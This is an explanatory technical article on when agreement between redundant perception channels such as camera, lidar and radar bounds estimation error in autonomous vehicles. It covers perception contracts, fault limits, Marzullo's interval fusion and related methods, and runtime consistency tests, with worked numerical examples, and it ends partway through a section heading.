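# When agreement between redundant perception channels guarantees a bounded error

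## What does a safety proof need from perception?

Perception is the part of an autonomous machine that turns sensor data into estimates of its surroundings, such as where the lane runs, how fast the car in front is going, and how far away an obstacle is. A safety proof is a mathematical argument that the machine never enters a dangerous state, and it needs a number that the perception error never exceeds. Cars, aircraft and robots often make the same estimate through different sensors, and their designers take agreement between the results as a sign that the results are right, but such a sign is not enough for a safety proof.

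### The pipeline and a running example

A car is driving towards a stationary obstacle. It has a camera, a lidar (which times reflected laser pulses) and a radar (which uses radio waves), and separate software for each sensor estimates the distance to the obstacle in metres. A *channel* is one complete path from sensor data to an estimate, so the camera and its software together count as one channel. The *error* of a channel is the absolute difference between its estimate and the true value. A fusion step merges the three estimates into one, here by picking the middle one. A planner then chooses between driving on and stopping, a controller turns that choice into throttle and brake commands, the car moves, and the cycle starts again.

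Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write such a loop as four equations, with sₜ for the true state at time t and eₜ for the conditions in the environment:

- Sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- Perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- Control: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- Dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

The planner and controller are both part of π, which receives the estimate ŝₜ instead of the true state sₜ. Any error in the estimate therefore directly affects the commands.

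Suppose the car travels at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h), brakes at 6 m/s² and decides every half second whether to brake. Once it brakes, it needs 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 m to stop, and it covers another 6 m between decisions. It must therefore brake whenever the true gap is 18 m or less. Since the controller has only an estimate of the gap, its designer adds a 1 m margin and makes the car brake whenever the estimate is 19 m or less. If the estimate is never wrong by more than b = 1 m, a true gap of 18 m or less always produces an estimate of 19 m or less, and a car that starts far enough away always stops in time. This small but complete safety proof uses only the bound b, so it holds whatever causes the error and whether the error drifts, jumps or stays constant.

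### Splitting the proof in two

The argument shows that the car is safe if the estimate stays within 1 m of the truth, but someone still has to show that the estimate stays that close.

Computer scientists call this division of labour assume-guarantee reasoning. One proves each component correct under assumptions about the rest of the system, and then shows that the rest of the system meets those assumptions. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply it to an aircraft that taxis by camera. They put the controller and the dynamics into one subsystem, M₁, and the sensor and the perception network into another, M₂. Their notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies the assumption A, the system also has the property P. The rule is then:

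⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩

where M₁ ‖ M₂ is the whole system. For the car, P is "no collision" and A is "at every decision the estimate lies within 1 m of the true distance". The braking arithmetic established ⟨A, M₁, P⟩. The premise ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, which concerns the camera, lidar and radar, remains open.

Engineers have good tools for the controller's half of the proof. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses a theorem prover to show that a robot avoids obstacles despite uncertain sensors and imperfect actuators. Its models can let a position sensor return any value within an error range, so one proof covers every sensor whose error stays within that range. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats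 the perception error as an adversary's input and checks whether the system stays safe under the worst possible sequence of errors up to a time limit.

One can also reason backwards and work out how much error the controller can tolerate. A uniform error bound of 1 m is stricter than the braking rule requires. The estimate only has to be 19 m or less whenever the true gap is 18 m or less. An underestimate at worst makes the car stop early, and an error of 5 m at a distance of 60 m has no effect. Păsăreanu and colleagues automatically compute the *weakest assumption*, the condition that a perception component satisfies if and only if the complete system is safe with it.

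They do not prove that the real perception component satisfies it. They call that infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody has a good mathematical model of the sensor and its surroundings. More recent guarantees depend on the same condition. *VISION-SLS* (2026), a method for controlling vehicles from learned perception, reports 100% safety on a small-scale racing benchmark where an earlier method had reported 93%. It offers "hard guarantees on safety given a valid overbound" on the perception error, so the guarantees no longer apply if the error exceeds that bound.

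### Why learned perception has no ordinary specification

Perception software is hard to verify the way one verifies other software, by comparing the program with a specification. The specification for a sorting routine is short: the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. The specification for the camera channel would have to give the correct distance for every possible image. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) puts the number of possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels at 256 to the power of 1,800,000.

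A bigger problem than size is that nobody knows how to specify, in terms of pixels, which images show an obstacle at 20 m. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lane, which is hard to define through pixel intensities even though the requirement that the car stay in its lane is easy to state. Existing verification tools for neural networks typically check local robustness, meaning that small changes to an image barely change the output. A camera channel that overestimates the distance by 3 m on one image and on all similar images still passes that check.

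The solution was to start from the requirement on the whole system and derive from it what perception must deliver. The 2018 paper took this approach in proposing contracts for neural networks, using the example of an emergency braking system that must stop the car within three seconds of a red light. Hsieh and colleagues replaced the perception system of a lane-keeping car with a function M that assigns to each true state a set of possible estimates, and checked that the controller was safe with every estimate in the set. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *perception contract* for a stated bound on perception error that the proof for the rest of the system takes as given. The bound may vary with the situation because, as Astorga and colleagues point out, a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error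 than a car at the edge.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, who studied automated landing and drone racing, define a contract M by two conditions:

- *Conformance*: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the actual estimate lies in the set M(x) for the true state x.
- *Correctness*: the system meets its safety requirement when M stands in for the real perception.

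If both conditions hold and the contract covers every state the system can reach, the real system meets the requirement. In the running example, M(d) is the interval from d − 1 to d + 1, and the braking argument proves correctness. Widening the interval makes conformance easier but correctness harder. With 4 m on either side, the car has to brake at an estimated distance of 22 m to be safe.

Conformance is the weak point because the evidence for it comes from samples. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives separate statistical error bounds for different regions of the state space. These are tighter than a single bound for the whole space, but they are still inferred from data. Peper and colleagues warn that a change in visual conditions after deployment can invalidate the assumed bound, even though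 the proof itself is unchanged. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) studied 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which perception errors had led to safety violations. They inferred the set of true states that could have produced each perception output and had the controller act on the riskiest state in that set. This restored safety in 33 scenarios. For the other 12, they point to places where the set inferred from data had failed to conform.

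### Why agreement is tempting, and what it leaves open

Conformance that testing cannot settle in advance is also hard to check while the car drives, because the car has no access to the true distance. Astorga and colleagues compare the true value in a contract to a ghost variable, a variable that appears in a correctness proof but that the program never reads. Monitoring a contract directly therefore requires special settings, such as a site with enough extra sensors to measure the car's true position.

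Redundancy enters the proof as a way to check perception against other sensors. Each sensor supplies an estimate with its own error, although Păsăreanu and colleagues briefly suggest that other sensors might sometimes supply the actual values. The car can always compute how far apart its channels' estimates are. Two estimates are in *agreement* if they differ by at most a chosen tolerance δ. A *consistency test* is a run-time check that passes when the channels' outputs are compatible and fails otherwise. The simplest one requires every pair of channels to agree. With δ = 0.5 m, readings of 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 m pass easily.

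Let d be the true distance and let channel i report yᵢ = d + eᵢ, where eᵢ is its error with a sign, positive if the estimate is too long. The difference between two channels is

yᵢ − yⱼ = (d + eᵢ) − (d + eⱼ) = eᵢ − eⱼ

so the true distance drops out. Now add the same amount c to every error. The difference becomes (eᵢ + c) − (eⱼ + c), which is again eᵢ − eⱼ. Every difference stays the same whatever c is, and c can be as large as one likes. Differences alone therefore put no bound on the error at all.

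The three readings above could come from different situations. In the table, each channel's error stays constant while the car applies its braking rule to the middle reading.

| True distance | Errors of the three channels | Largest difference | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.1 m | −0.1, 0.0, +0.1 m | 0.2 m | The car stops 2.1 m before the obstacle |
| 23.1 m | −3.1, −3.0, −2.9 m | 0.2 m | The car stops 5.1 m before the obstacle |
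| 17.1 m | +2.9, +3.0, +3.1 m | 0.2 m | The car hits the obstacle at about 3.3 m/s |

The error at 23.1 m does not affect when the car brakes. The car drives on for another half second and brakes at a true distance of 17.1 m, as it would with a perfect estimate. At 17.1 m, an error of the same size in the other direction causes a crash, because the car drives on for half a second when it should already be braking.

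The readings are identical in all three rows, so no test that the car runs on them can tell the rows apart. Watching the readings over time does not help either, as long as the offset stays constant. Half a second later, the middle reading is 14.1 m in every row.

A *shared error* is an error that several channels make together, so that their estimates still agree. The derivation does not show that shared errors are common. A camera, a lidar and a radar work on different physical principles, so it may well be rare for all three to be 3 m out in the same direction. But showing this requires evidence about the sensors from outside their readings.

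Stating such claims precisely requires a definition of a fault. A channel is *nonfaulty* on an input if its error there is at most a chosen ε, and *faulty* otherwise, whatever the cause. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) likewise counts it as a fault when a neural network with no defect in its code or hardware gives a wrong answer on an unfamiliar input. An engineer can then assume a *fault limit* f, meaning that at most f of the n channels are faulty at the same time. This kind of assumption can turn agreement into an error bound. Or the engineer can assume *independence*, meaning that one channel being faulty does not change the probability that another is. Independence limits the probability of a shared error but does not rule one out.

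### Detection, identification and certification

Antonante and colleagues distinguish two tasks for a system that monitors perception. *Detection* means showing that at least one channel is faulty. *Identification* means showing which channels are faulty, which matters because some faults are more serious than others and engineers need to know what to repair. A safety proof depends on a third task, *certification*, which means showing, under stated assumptions, that the error is at most a given bound.

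With ε = 0.25 m, two nonfaulty channels can differ by at most 0.5 m. If the camera reads 20.0 m, the lidar 20.1 m and the radar 26.0 m, at least one channel must be faulty, regardless of how many faults can occur. Concluding that the radar is faulty requires the further assumption that at most one channel is faulty at a time. Without that assumption, the obstacle could be 26.0 m away, in which case the radar is right and the camera and lidar share an error of about 6 m.

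Readings are not certified as correct just because a monitor detects no fault. For example, if an obstacle is at 17.1 m and three channels read 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 m, all three are faulty, but the consistency test still passes.

However, certification can succeed even when the faulty channel cannot be identified. For example, three channels might read 20.0, 20.4 and 20.8 m, with at most one of them faulty. A nonfaulty channel's error is at most 0.25 m, so the outer two, which differ by 0.8 m, cannot both be nonfaulty. The middle channel must therefore be nonfaulty, although the readings don't show which of the other two is faulty. Its error is well within the 1 m that the braking proof allows, so the car can safely act on the middle reading before anyone knows which channel to repair.

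## How does a limit on faults turn agreement into an error bound?

Channels whose readings lie close together can still share an error of any size. But if at most f channels are faulty at the same time, any f + 1 channels include at least one whose error is at most ε. If those f + 1 channels agree, their readings are all close to that channel's reading, so none of them can be far from the truth.

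### Bounding the error of f + 1 agreeing channels

Let d be the true distance, and suppose that f + 1 channels agree pairwise within δ. At least one of them, channel k, is nonfaulty, so |yₖ − d| ≤ ε. Every other channel j in the group agrees with channel k, so |yⱼ − yₖ| ≤ δ. By the triangle inequality,

|yⱼ − d| ≤ |yⱼ − yₖ| + |yₖ − d| ≤ δ + ε

Each channel in the group therefore has an error of at most ε + δ. This bound holds even if we don't know which channel is k, and regardless of what the channels outside the group read.

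For example, a car might have only a camera and a lidar, at most one of them faulty at a time, with ε = 0.2 m and δ = 0.3 m. If the camera reads 20.0 m and the lidar reads 20.3 m, they agree, so each reading is within 0.5 m of the true distance. This is less than the 1 m error allowed in the braking proof.

No smaller bound holds for both channels. If the obstacle is at 19.8 m, the camera is nonfaulty with an error of 0.2 m and the lidar is off by 0.5 m. If it is at 20.5 m, the lidar is nonfaulty and the camera is off by 0.5 m. The car can get a smaller bound by using the midpoint of the two readings, 20.15 m, which lies within δ/2 of each. Its error is at most ε + δ/2, or 0.35 m.

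The tolerance also affects how often the test fails. Two nonfaulty channels can differ by up to 2ε, here 0.4 m, so with δ = 0.3 m the test sometimes fails when nothing is wrong. For example, it fails if the obstacle is at 20.0 m and the channels read 19.8 and 20.2 m. Setting δ = 2ε prevents these false alarms but raises the bound to 3ε, or 0.6 m.

The bound is guaranteed only if at most f channels are faulty, because f + 1 faulty channels can agree on any value. If the obstacle is at 17.1 m and two faulty channels read 20.0 and 20.1 m, the calculation still gives a bound of 0.5 m, although both readings are off by about 3 m.

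### The median of 2f + 1 channels

With 2f + 1 channels, a car can get a bound without agreement by taking the median estimate. The median and the f estimates below it make f + 1 estimates, so at least one comes from a nonfaulty channel and is no lower than d − ε. The median is at least as high as that estimate, so it is also no lower than d − ε. By the same argument, applied to the median and the f estimates above it, the median is no higher than d + ε. Its error is therefore at most ε, however far apart the estimates are. With f = 1, ε = 0.2 m and readings of 20.1, 20.3 and 35.0 m, the car can use 20.3 m and be wrong by at most 0.2 m.

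No rule can guarantee a bounded error with 2f channels if up to f of them may be faulty. Suppose f channels read 20 m and the other f read 60 m. Either half could be right, so the obstacle could be at either distance, and any single answer is wrong by at least 20 m in one of the two cases. Moving the readings further apart increases this error without limit.

Checking for agreement reduces the number of channels needed from three to two if one may be faulty, and from five to three if two may be. However, the error bound is larger, and it holds only while the channels agree. When the camera and the lidar disagree, the same proof bounds each error only by ε plus their actual difference, which can be any size. The designer then has no bound known in advance to use in the braking proof and has to plan another response, such as stopping.

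### Marzullo's interval fusion

Both proofs use the same ε for every channel, but real sensors differ in accuracy, and a sensor's accuracy can change with distance or weather. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) allowed for this by having each sensor report an interval that should contain the true value. He was writing about process control, where a computer runs equipment such as a chemical reaction vessel.

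A channel with estimate y and error bound ε reports the interval from y − ε to y + ε, and it is faulty if that interval does not contain the true value. The intervals must all refer to the same moment, so Marzullo adjusts old readings using a limit on how fast the quantity can change. If a distance can shrink at up to 12 m/s, a lidar reading from 50 milliseconds ago may now be 0.6 m too long, so the lower end of its interval has to move down by 0.6 m.

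Given n intervals and a fault limit f, the method finds the smallest and the largest value that lie in at least n − f of the intervals. It works as follows:

1. Sort all the interval ends in ascending order.
2. Go through them from the lowest, adding one to a count at each lower end and subtracting one after each upper end.
3. Let l be the first value at which the count reaches n − f.
4. Go through them from the highest in the same way to find h.
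5. Return the interval from l to h.

Suppose four channels have ε = 0.4 m and estimates of 20.0, 20.3, 20.6 and 22.4 m. Their intervals are [19.6, 20.4], [19.9, 20.7], [20.2, 21.0] and [22.0, 22.8], and the count develops like this:

| Stretch of road | Intervals that contain it |
|---|---|
| 19.6 to 19.9 m | 1 |
| 19.9 to 20.2 m | 2 |
| 20.2 to 20.4 m | 3 |
| 20.4 to 20.7 m | 2 |
| 20.7 to 21.0 m | 1 |
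| 21.0 to 22.0 m | 0 |
| 22.0 to 22.8 m | 1 |

For f = 1, the count has to reach 3, and the output is [20.2, 20.4]. For f = 2, it has to reach 2, and the output is [19.9, 20.7]. The midpoint is 20.3 m in both cases, but the bound on its error rises from 0.1 m to 0.4 m because the designer has allowed for a second fault.

The method is *sound*, meaning that its output contains the true value whenever the fault limit holds. At least n − f channels are then nonfaulty, and their intervals all contain the true value, so the true value lies in at least n − f intervals. Since l is the smallest point that lies in that many intervals and h is the largest, the true value lies between them.

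The same argument shows that the output exists whenever the limit holds, so an empty output proves that the assumed limit is wrong. For example, the four intervals above have no point in common, so they produce no output with f = 0, and at least one channel must be faulty. An output can still exist when the limit is wrong, because faulty intervals can overlap too.

Marzullo also considers what a controller should do with an interval. In one of his examples, a relief valve must open when the pressure exceeds a ceiling. He proposes opening it if any pressure in the interval exceeds the ceiling, and accepts that it will sometimes open unnecessarily. Likewise, the car can brake whenever any distance in the interval is 18 m or less. If the fault limit holds, it then always brakes in time, though a wide interval makes it brake earlier than necessary.

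Engineers had long protected digital signals by sending 2f + 1 copies to a voter that picks the majority value. Exact voting works for digital copies, but two real sensors rarely return the same number. Marzullo notes that his method gives the same result as the voter when the intervals shrink to points and n is at least 2f + 1.

### How wide the output can be

An interval that contains the true distance but stretches from 20 to 60 m is of little use to a planner. Marzullo proves that for n ≥ 2f + 1 the output is no wider than the (2f + 1)-th narrowest of the input intervals.

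At least n − f intervals contain l, and at least n − f contain h, so at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f contain both, and therefore the whole output. In the worst case these are the n − 2f widest intervals, so the output is never wider than the (2f + 1)-th narrowest input interval. If every channel has the same ε, the output is at most 2ε wide and its midpoint is at most ε from the truth, which is the same bound as for the median.

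When n ≤ 2f, the counting argument no longer guarantees that any single input interval contains both ends of the output. For f = 2, two intervals of [19.6, 20.4] and two of [59.6, 60.4] produce the output [19.6, 60.4], which is sound but about 50 times as wide as any input.

Agreement can still keep the output narrow in this range. With n = f + 1, a point only has to lie in one interval, so the output runs from the lowest endpoint to the highest. If all the channels have the same ε and agree within δ, the output is at most 2ε + δ wide. The camera and the lidar from the first example report [19.8, 20.2] and [20.1, 20.5], so the output is [19.8, 20.5], and its midpoint is wrong by at most 0.35 m, as before.

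The width theorem for n ≥ 2f + 1 may not give a useful bound when channels report their own uncertainty, because a faulty channel can report an interval that is far too wide, and this interval may be the one that limits the output's width. Suppose f = 1 and two nonfaulty intervals, [19.6, 20.4] and [20.4, 21.2], meet at the true distance of 20.4 m. A third channel reports [10, 30]. Every point from 19.6 to 21.2 m lies in at least two intervals, so the output is 1.6 m wide, twice the width of either nonfaulty interval. The output cannot be wider than that here, because every point that lies in f + 1 intervals lies in at least one nonfaulty interval, so neither end of the output can be further from the truth than the width of the widest nonfaulty interval.

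Marzullo requires n ≥ 3f + 1 so that the output fits inside at least f + 1 input intervals. At least one of those intervals is nonfaulty, so the output is no wider than some nonfaulty interval. Under this condition, tolerating one fault takes four channels instead of three.

The count shows only that the output is no wider than the (2f + 1)-th narrowest nonfaulty interval. His theorem states a sharper limit, the width of the (f + 1)-th narrowest, which is too strong. With f = 1 and the obstacle at 20 m, suppose four nonfaulty channels report [19, 20], [20, 21], [19, 21] and [19, 21]. Every point from 19 to 21 m lies in at least three of these intervals, so the output is 2 m wide, although the second-narrowest interval is 1 m wide.

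### A sudden jump, and how to avoid it

If the fourth estimate in the worked example falls from 22.4 to 20.9 m, its interval becomes [20.5, 21.3]. For f = 1, two separate stretches, 20.2 to 20.4 m and 20.5 to 20.7 m, each lie in three intervals. The true distance could be in either stretch, so the output must cover both, which makes it [20.2, 20.7]. It also includes the gap between them, where the true distance cannot be.

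The upper end of the output jumps from 20.4 to 20.7 m. As long as the lower end of the fourth interval is above 20.7 m, even by a millimetre, the output is [20.2, 20.4]. When it reaches 20.7 m, the point 20.7 lies in three intervals and the output grows by 0.3 m. Both outputs contain the true value, so the jump does not affect the error bound. However, Rushby (2002) points out in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* that the jump can pass through the control laws to the actuators and disturb the machine.

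The computer scientist Leslie Lamport had asked for a fusion method without such jumps, one that satisfies a *Lipschitz condition*. Here this means that if every endpoint of every input interval moves by less than some amount, the endpoints of the output also move by less than that amount. Schmid and Schossmaier (2001) found such a method in *How to reconcile fault-tolerant interval intersection with the Lipschitz condition*. Its output runs from the (f + 1)-th largest of the lower endpoints to the (f + 1)-th smallest of the upper endpoints.

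Soundness follows from the counting argument used for the median. At least one of the f + 1 largest lower ends belongs to a nonfaulty interval, so it is no higher than the true value. The (f + 1)-th largest is the smallest of these, so it is also no higher than the true value. The same argument applies to the upper ends, with the order reversed. If all intervals are equally wide and n = 2f + 1, the output is exactly the median plus or minus ε.

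For the four channels, the two methods give:

| Fourth interval | f | Marzullo | Schmid and Schossmaier |
|---|---|---|---|
| [22.0, 22.8] | 1 | [20.2, 20.4] | [20.2, 20.7] |
| [20.5, 21.3] | 1 | [20.2, 20.7] | [20.2, 20.7] |
| [22.0, 22.8] | 2 | [19.9, 20.7] | [19.9, 21.0] |
| [20.5, 21.3] | 2 | [19.9, 21.0] | [19.9, 21.0] |

The smoother method returns a wider interval when one channel is far from the others. For f = 1, its first output is 0.5 m wide instead of 0.2 m. Schmid and Schossmaier prove that any sound method that satisfies the Lipschitz condition returns an interval that contains theirs, so the extra width is unavoidable. They also show that the two methods perform equally well in the worst case.

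First discarding any interval that does not overlap Marzullo's output can restore the narrower output, but it does not remove the jump. Such an interval must be faulty if the fault limit holds, so discarding the fourth channel reduces both n and f by one and gives [20.2, 20.4] again. As soon as the fourth channel's interval touched 20.7 m, the channel would be included again and the output would jump.

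Many planners want a single number instead of an interval. Schmid and Schossmaier recommend the midpoint of Marzullo's interval to minimize the worst-case error. The Brooks-Iyengar algorithm instead averages the midpoints of all stretches that lie in at least n − f intervals, weighting each midpoint by the number of intervals that contain its stretch. Ao, Wang and colleagues give an example with five sensors and one fault in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms*. The stretches 1.5 to 2.7, 2.7 to 2.8 and 2.8 to 3.2 have weights 4, 5 and 4, so the weighted average is about 2.63. The algorithm returns the same interval as Marzullo's method, [1.5, 3.2], so the average could be wrong by up to 1.13, compared with 0.85 for the midpoint.

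The average serves a different purpose, which is to limit how much results differ between computers in a network when a faulty sensor may send each one a different value. Ao and colleagues prove a tighter limit on this difference for Brooks-Iyengar than for Marzullo's method. This limit does not bound the error, because two computers can obtain nearly the same number and both be wrong.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

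Rushby observed that Marzullo's paper does not explicitly prove that its interval always exists and always contains the true value. He proved both with PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. He noted that both results also hold for Schmid and Schossmaier's method, because its output always contains Marzullo's interval.

His formal model takes as axioms that a nonfaulty sensor's interval contains the true value and that at most f sensors are faulty. PVS then checks that at least n − f sensors are nonfaulty, and that the true value therefore lies in at least n − f intervals.

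To show that the lower end of the output exists, Rushby takes the largest lower end that is no higher than the true value. Every interval that contains the true value also contains this point, because its own lower end cannot lie between this point and the true value. The point therefore lies in at least n − f intervals, which makes it a candidate for the lower end of the output. The smallest candidate can be no higher than the true value. The same argument in reverse applies to the upper end.

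The machine check leaves almost no doubt that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but it does not test the axioms themselves. The PVS file assumes that at most f sensors are faulty, without specifying which ones, and whoever applies the theorem to a car has to show that its channels satisfy this assumption.

### Positions and other multidimensional estimates

A car usually needs an obstacle's position, which has two or three coordinates. The ε + δ bound still holds, because the triangle inequality also applies to distances in space. If f + 1 channels report positions within δ of each other and a nonfaulty channel's position is within ε of the true position, each position in the group is within ε + δ of the true position.

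Interval fusion is harder to extend to multiple dimensions. In *Masking Failures of Multidimensional Sensors*, Chew and Marzullo (1990) let each sensor report a region, such as a rectangle or a circle. The fused region is the smallest region of the same shape that covers every point in at least n − f of the reported regions. It contains the true position for any f, by the same argument as for intervals, but keeping it small takes more sensors than it does for intervals.

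Suppose each of n sensors reports a box in m dimensions with sides parallel to the axes, and at most f sensors are faulty. Guaranteeing that the output is no larger than some input requires n > 2mf. Masking one fault therefore takes three sensors on a line, five in a plane and seven in space. If the sensors report circles or spheres instead, the guarantee requires n > (m + 1)f. Masking one fault in a plane then takes four sensors, but the output is harder to compute.

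A designer can also fuse each coordinate separately and combine the results into a box. For boxes, this gives the same guarantee on size and is fast in any number of dimensions. But it discards information, because it still uses a sensor's second coordinate even when the first is impossible.

If all the boxes have the same size and orientation, the requirement is again n > 2f in any number of dimensions. This applies when the channels share one error bound per coordinate. With three such channels and f = 1, the median of each coordinate is within ε of the truth. The first coordinate may come from the camera and the second from the radar, so the combined position may be one that no channel reported.

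### Why the fault limit is hard to justify for learned channels

In Marzullo's work, a physical sensor is faulty if it behaves inconsistently with its specification. A learned perception channel has no such specification, so a fault has to be defined by the size of the error. The limit of f faulty channels then means that, on every input, at least n − f channels have an error of at most ε. This is a claim about the errors of all the channels together, and it resembles the conformance condition of a perception contract. It is weaker than requiring every channel to conform, since up to f of them may have larger errors on any given input, but it still has to hold in every situation the car can meet.

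Whether the fault limit holds also depends on ε. Suppose that on some input the three channels have errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0 m. With ε = 0.2 m, two channels are faulty and a limit of f = 1 fails, but with ε = 0.3 m only one is faulty and the limit holds. Reducing ε to get a smaller error bound therefore makes the fault limit harder to satisfy.

Learned channels can also fail on one image and recover on the next. Marzullo discusses sensors that fail and recover in this way, and shows that limiting the number of faulty sensors at each instant is then not enough. If the fusion step reads the channels one after another, it might read each one while it is faulty. The limit must therefore apply to the whole period in which the step collects its readings, with at most f different channels faulty over the course of that period.

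Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults*, studied short-lived faults on a real vehicle. They define a fault as an error above ε and describe each sensor by how many faulty measurements it can give within a window of a given length. They point out that these per-sensor limits do not justify any limit on simultaneous faults. All the sensors could fail in the same round while each stays within its own limit.

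The LandShark, an unmanned ground robot, estimated its speed from a left wheel encoder, a right wheel encoder and GPS. The researchers chose the error bounds from data recorded on grass, asphalt and snow, then fused the three sensors in 17 test runs, assuming that at most one was faulty at a time (f = 1). With error bounds of about 0.19 to 0.20 m/s, the fused interval missed the true speed in 3 of the worst 50 consecutive rounds. With bounds of about 0.12, 0.13 and 0.19 m/s, it missed in 27 of the worst 200 consecutive rounds. Each miss means that at least two of the three sensors were faulty at once. Slipping tyres, which the researchers mention as a cause of faults, can make both encoders read too high.

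Larger error bounds helped but did not solve the problem. Park and colleagues also tried bounds just wide enough that no measurement in the training data counted as faulty, but the test data contained a larger error than any in the training data.

They fuse twice. From the sensors' individual allowances, they calculate how many rounds in a window can break the limit f. They use a model of the vehicle's motion to carry the fused interval of each past round forward, then apply Marzullo's method to these intervals with that number as the new fault limit. For windows of 10 rounds and f = 1, at most 3 rounds can break the limit. The result contains the true speed even if the latest round is one of them, provided that every sensor stays within its allowance and the motion model is correct. This avoids assuming a limit on simultaneous faults, but the allowances came from recorded data.

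The same researchers consider attackers who take over a sensor. Marzullo's guarantee covers this case because the proof does not depend on why an interval is wrong. However, it does not guarantee that the attack will be detected. When a simulated attacker chose readings to make the fused interval as wide as possible, a check for intervals that did not overlap the fused one never detected the attack on the LandShark data.

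Setting f too low can do more harm than a missed detection. Suppose an obstacle is at 17.1 m, with ε = 0.4 m and f = 1. The radar correctly reads 17.1 m, while the camera reads 20.0 m and the lidar 20.1 m. The intervals are [16.7, 17.5], [19.6, 20.4] and [19.7, 20.5], and Marzullo's method returns [19.7, 20.4]. The rule for finding faulty channels rejects the radar because its interval does not overlap this output. But that rule is valid only when at most f channels are faulty, and two are faulty here. The system then removes the radar, lowers f to zero because it has supposedly found the one possible fault, and from then on fully trusts the two wrong channels.

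With f = 2, the output would have been [16.7, 20.5]. This interval is 3.8 m wide, but it contains the true distance. A car that brakes whenever any distance in the interval is 18 m or less would have stopped in time.

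## What can consistency tests tell about which channel is wrong?

Interval fusion can return a sound interval without identifying the faulty channel. To identify it, a monitor can test pairs of channels for consistency. One failed test shows only that two outputs conflict, so the monitor has to combine several results to determine which is wrong.

### Building a test from two object lists

So far each channel has reported a single distance. Real detectors report lists of objects, so a test must first work out which entries in two lists describe the same object at the same moment.

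*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) describes a consistency test for a camera and a lidar. The test keeps only the objects in a region of interest around the car, and the size of this region depends on the car's speed and steering angle. It compares every camera object with every lidar object and matches two if attributes such as class, distance, width and height agree within set thresholds. The test fails if any object is still unmatched after a timeout. It passes if the camera and lidar object lists are both empty.

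This test was tried on a model car, using a wooden pedestrian that only the lidar channel detected. The test failed when the pedestrian stood inside the region of interest and passed when it stood outside. It also passed when both channels detected a traffic light. These three static scenes show that the test works as designed, but not how often it gives a wrong result on a road.

A larger region of interest reveals more missed objects, but it also includes objects that only one sensor can see, which cause false alarms. Antonante and colleagues (2022) therefore compare two sensors only where their fields of view overlap, and only within 5 m of a drivable lane.

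Timing involves a similar trade-off. As in interval fusion, the test has to allow for readings taken at different moments. It can correct the older reading for the car's motion, or the designer can increase δ, which lets larger errors pass. A long timeout prevents false alarms by giving the slower sensor time to report an object. But with a half-second timeout, a car at 12 m/s travels another 6 m before the test fails.

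Both lists must also use the same coordinates. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that calibration faults can shift positions while each sensor still appears healthy. Comparing two sensors can reveal such a shift, but not which sensor is miscalibrated.

Matching can hide an error or make it look like a different kind of error. Suppose two traffic cones stand at 20 and 23 m, and the camera overestimates both distances by 3 m. The lidar reports 20 and 23 m, and the camera reports 23 and 26 m. A test with a small δ matches the two readings of 23 m, although they belong to different cones, and treats each of the other two readings as an object that the other channel missed. The test correctly fails, but it indicates missed objects instead of a distance error. In a long row of cones 3 m apart whose ends lie outside the region of interest, every reading would have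 a match and the test would pass.

Even with perfect matching, a tolerance of δ = 2ε, which avoids false alarms, lets some faults pass. With ε = 0.25 m and δ = 0.5 m, a channel with an error of 0.6 m passes if the other channel is off by 0.2 m in the same direction. When only one channel is faulty, the test is certain to detect the fault only if the error exceeds ε + δ, here 0.75 m, because the nonfaulty channel can offset up to 0.25 m of it. Reducing δ catches smaller faults but allows false alarms.

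### What PASS and FAIL prove

Antonante and colleagues describe a perception system by its *failure modes*, the particular ways in which a module or its output can be wrong, such as missing an obstacle. The *scope* of a test is the set of failure modes that it checks. They define three models of how a test responds to faults in its scope:

| Faults in the scope | OR | Weak-OR | Weaker-OR |
|---|---|---|---|
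| None | PASS | PASS | PASS |
| Some but not all | FAIL | FAIL | PASS or FAIL |
| All | FAIL | PASS or FAIL | PASS or FAIL |

In all three models, FAIL proves that there is a fault. Only in the OR model does PASS prove that there is no fault. A comparison between two channels cannot satisfy the OR model if the channels may share an error. In the Weak-OR model, PASS means that either both channels are faulty or neither is. In the Weaker-OR model, PASS proves nothing about which channels are faulty.

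A distance comparison with δ = 2ε fits the Weaker-OR model, because a lone fault with an error between ε and ε + δ can pass the comparison. It fits the Weak-OR model only if every faulty channel has an error above ε + δ.

With a smaller δ, even a FAIL no longer proves that an output is faulty. In their experiments, Antonante and colleagues count a position as faulty if it is off by more than 2.5 m, and their test fails if two positions differ by at least 2.5 m. Two outputs with errors of 1.5 m in opposite directions differ by 3 m, so they fail the test although neither is faulty.

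### Finding the smallest set of faults

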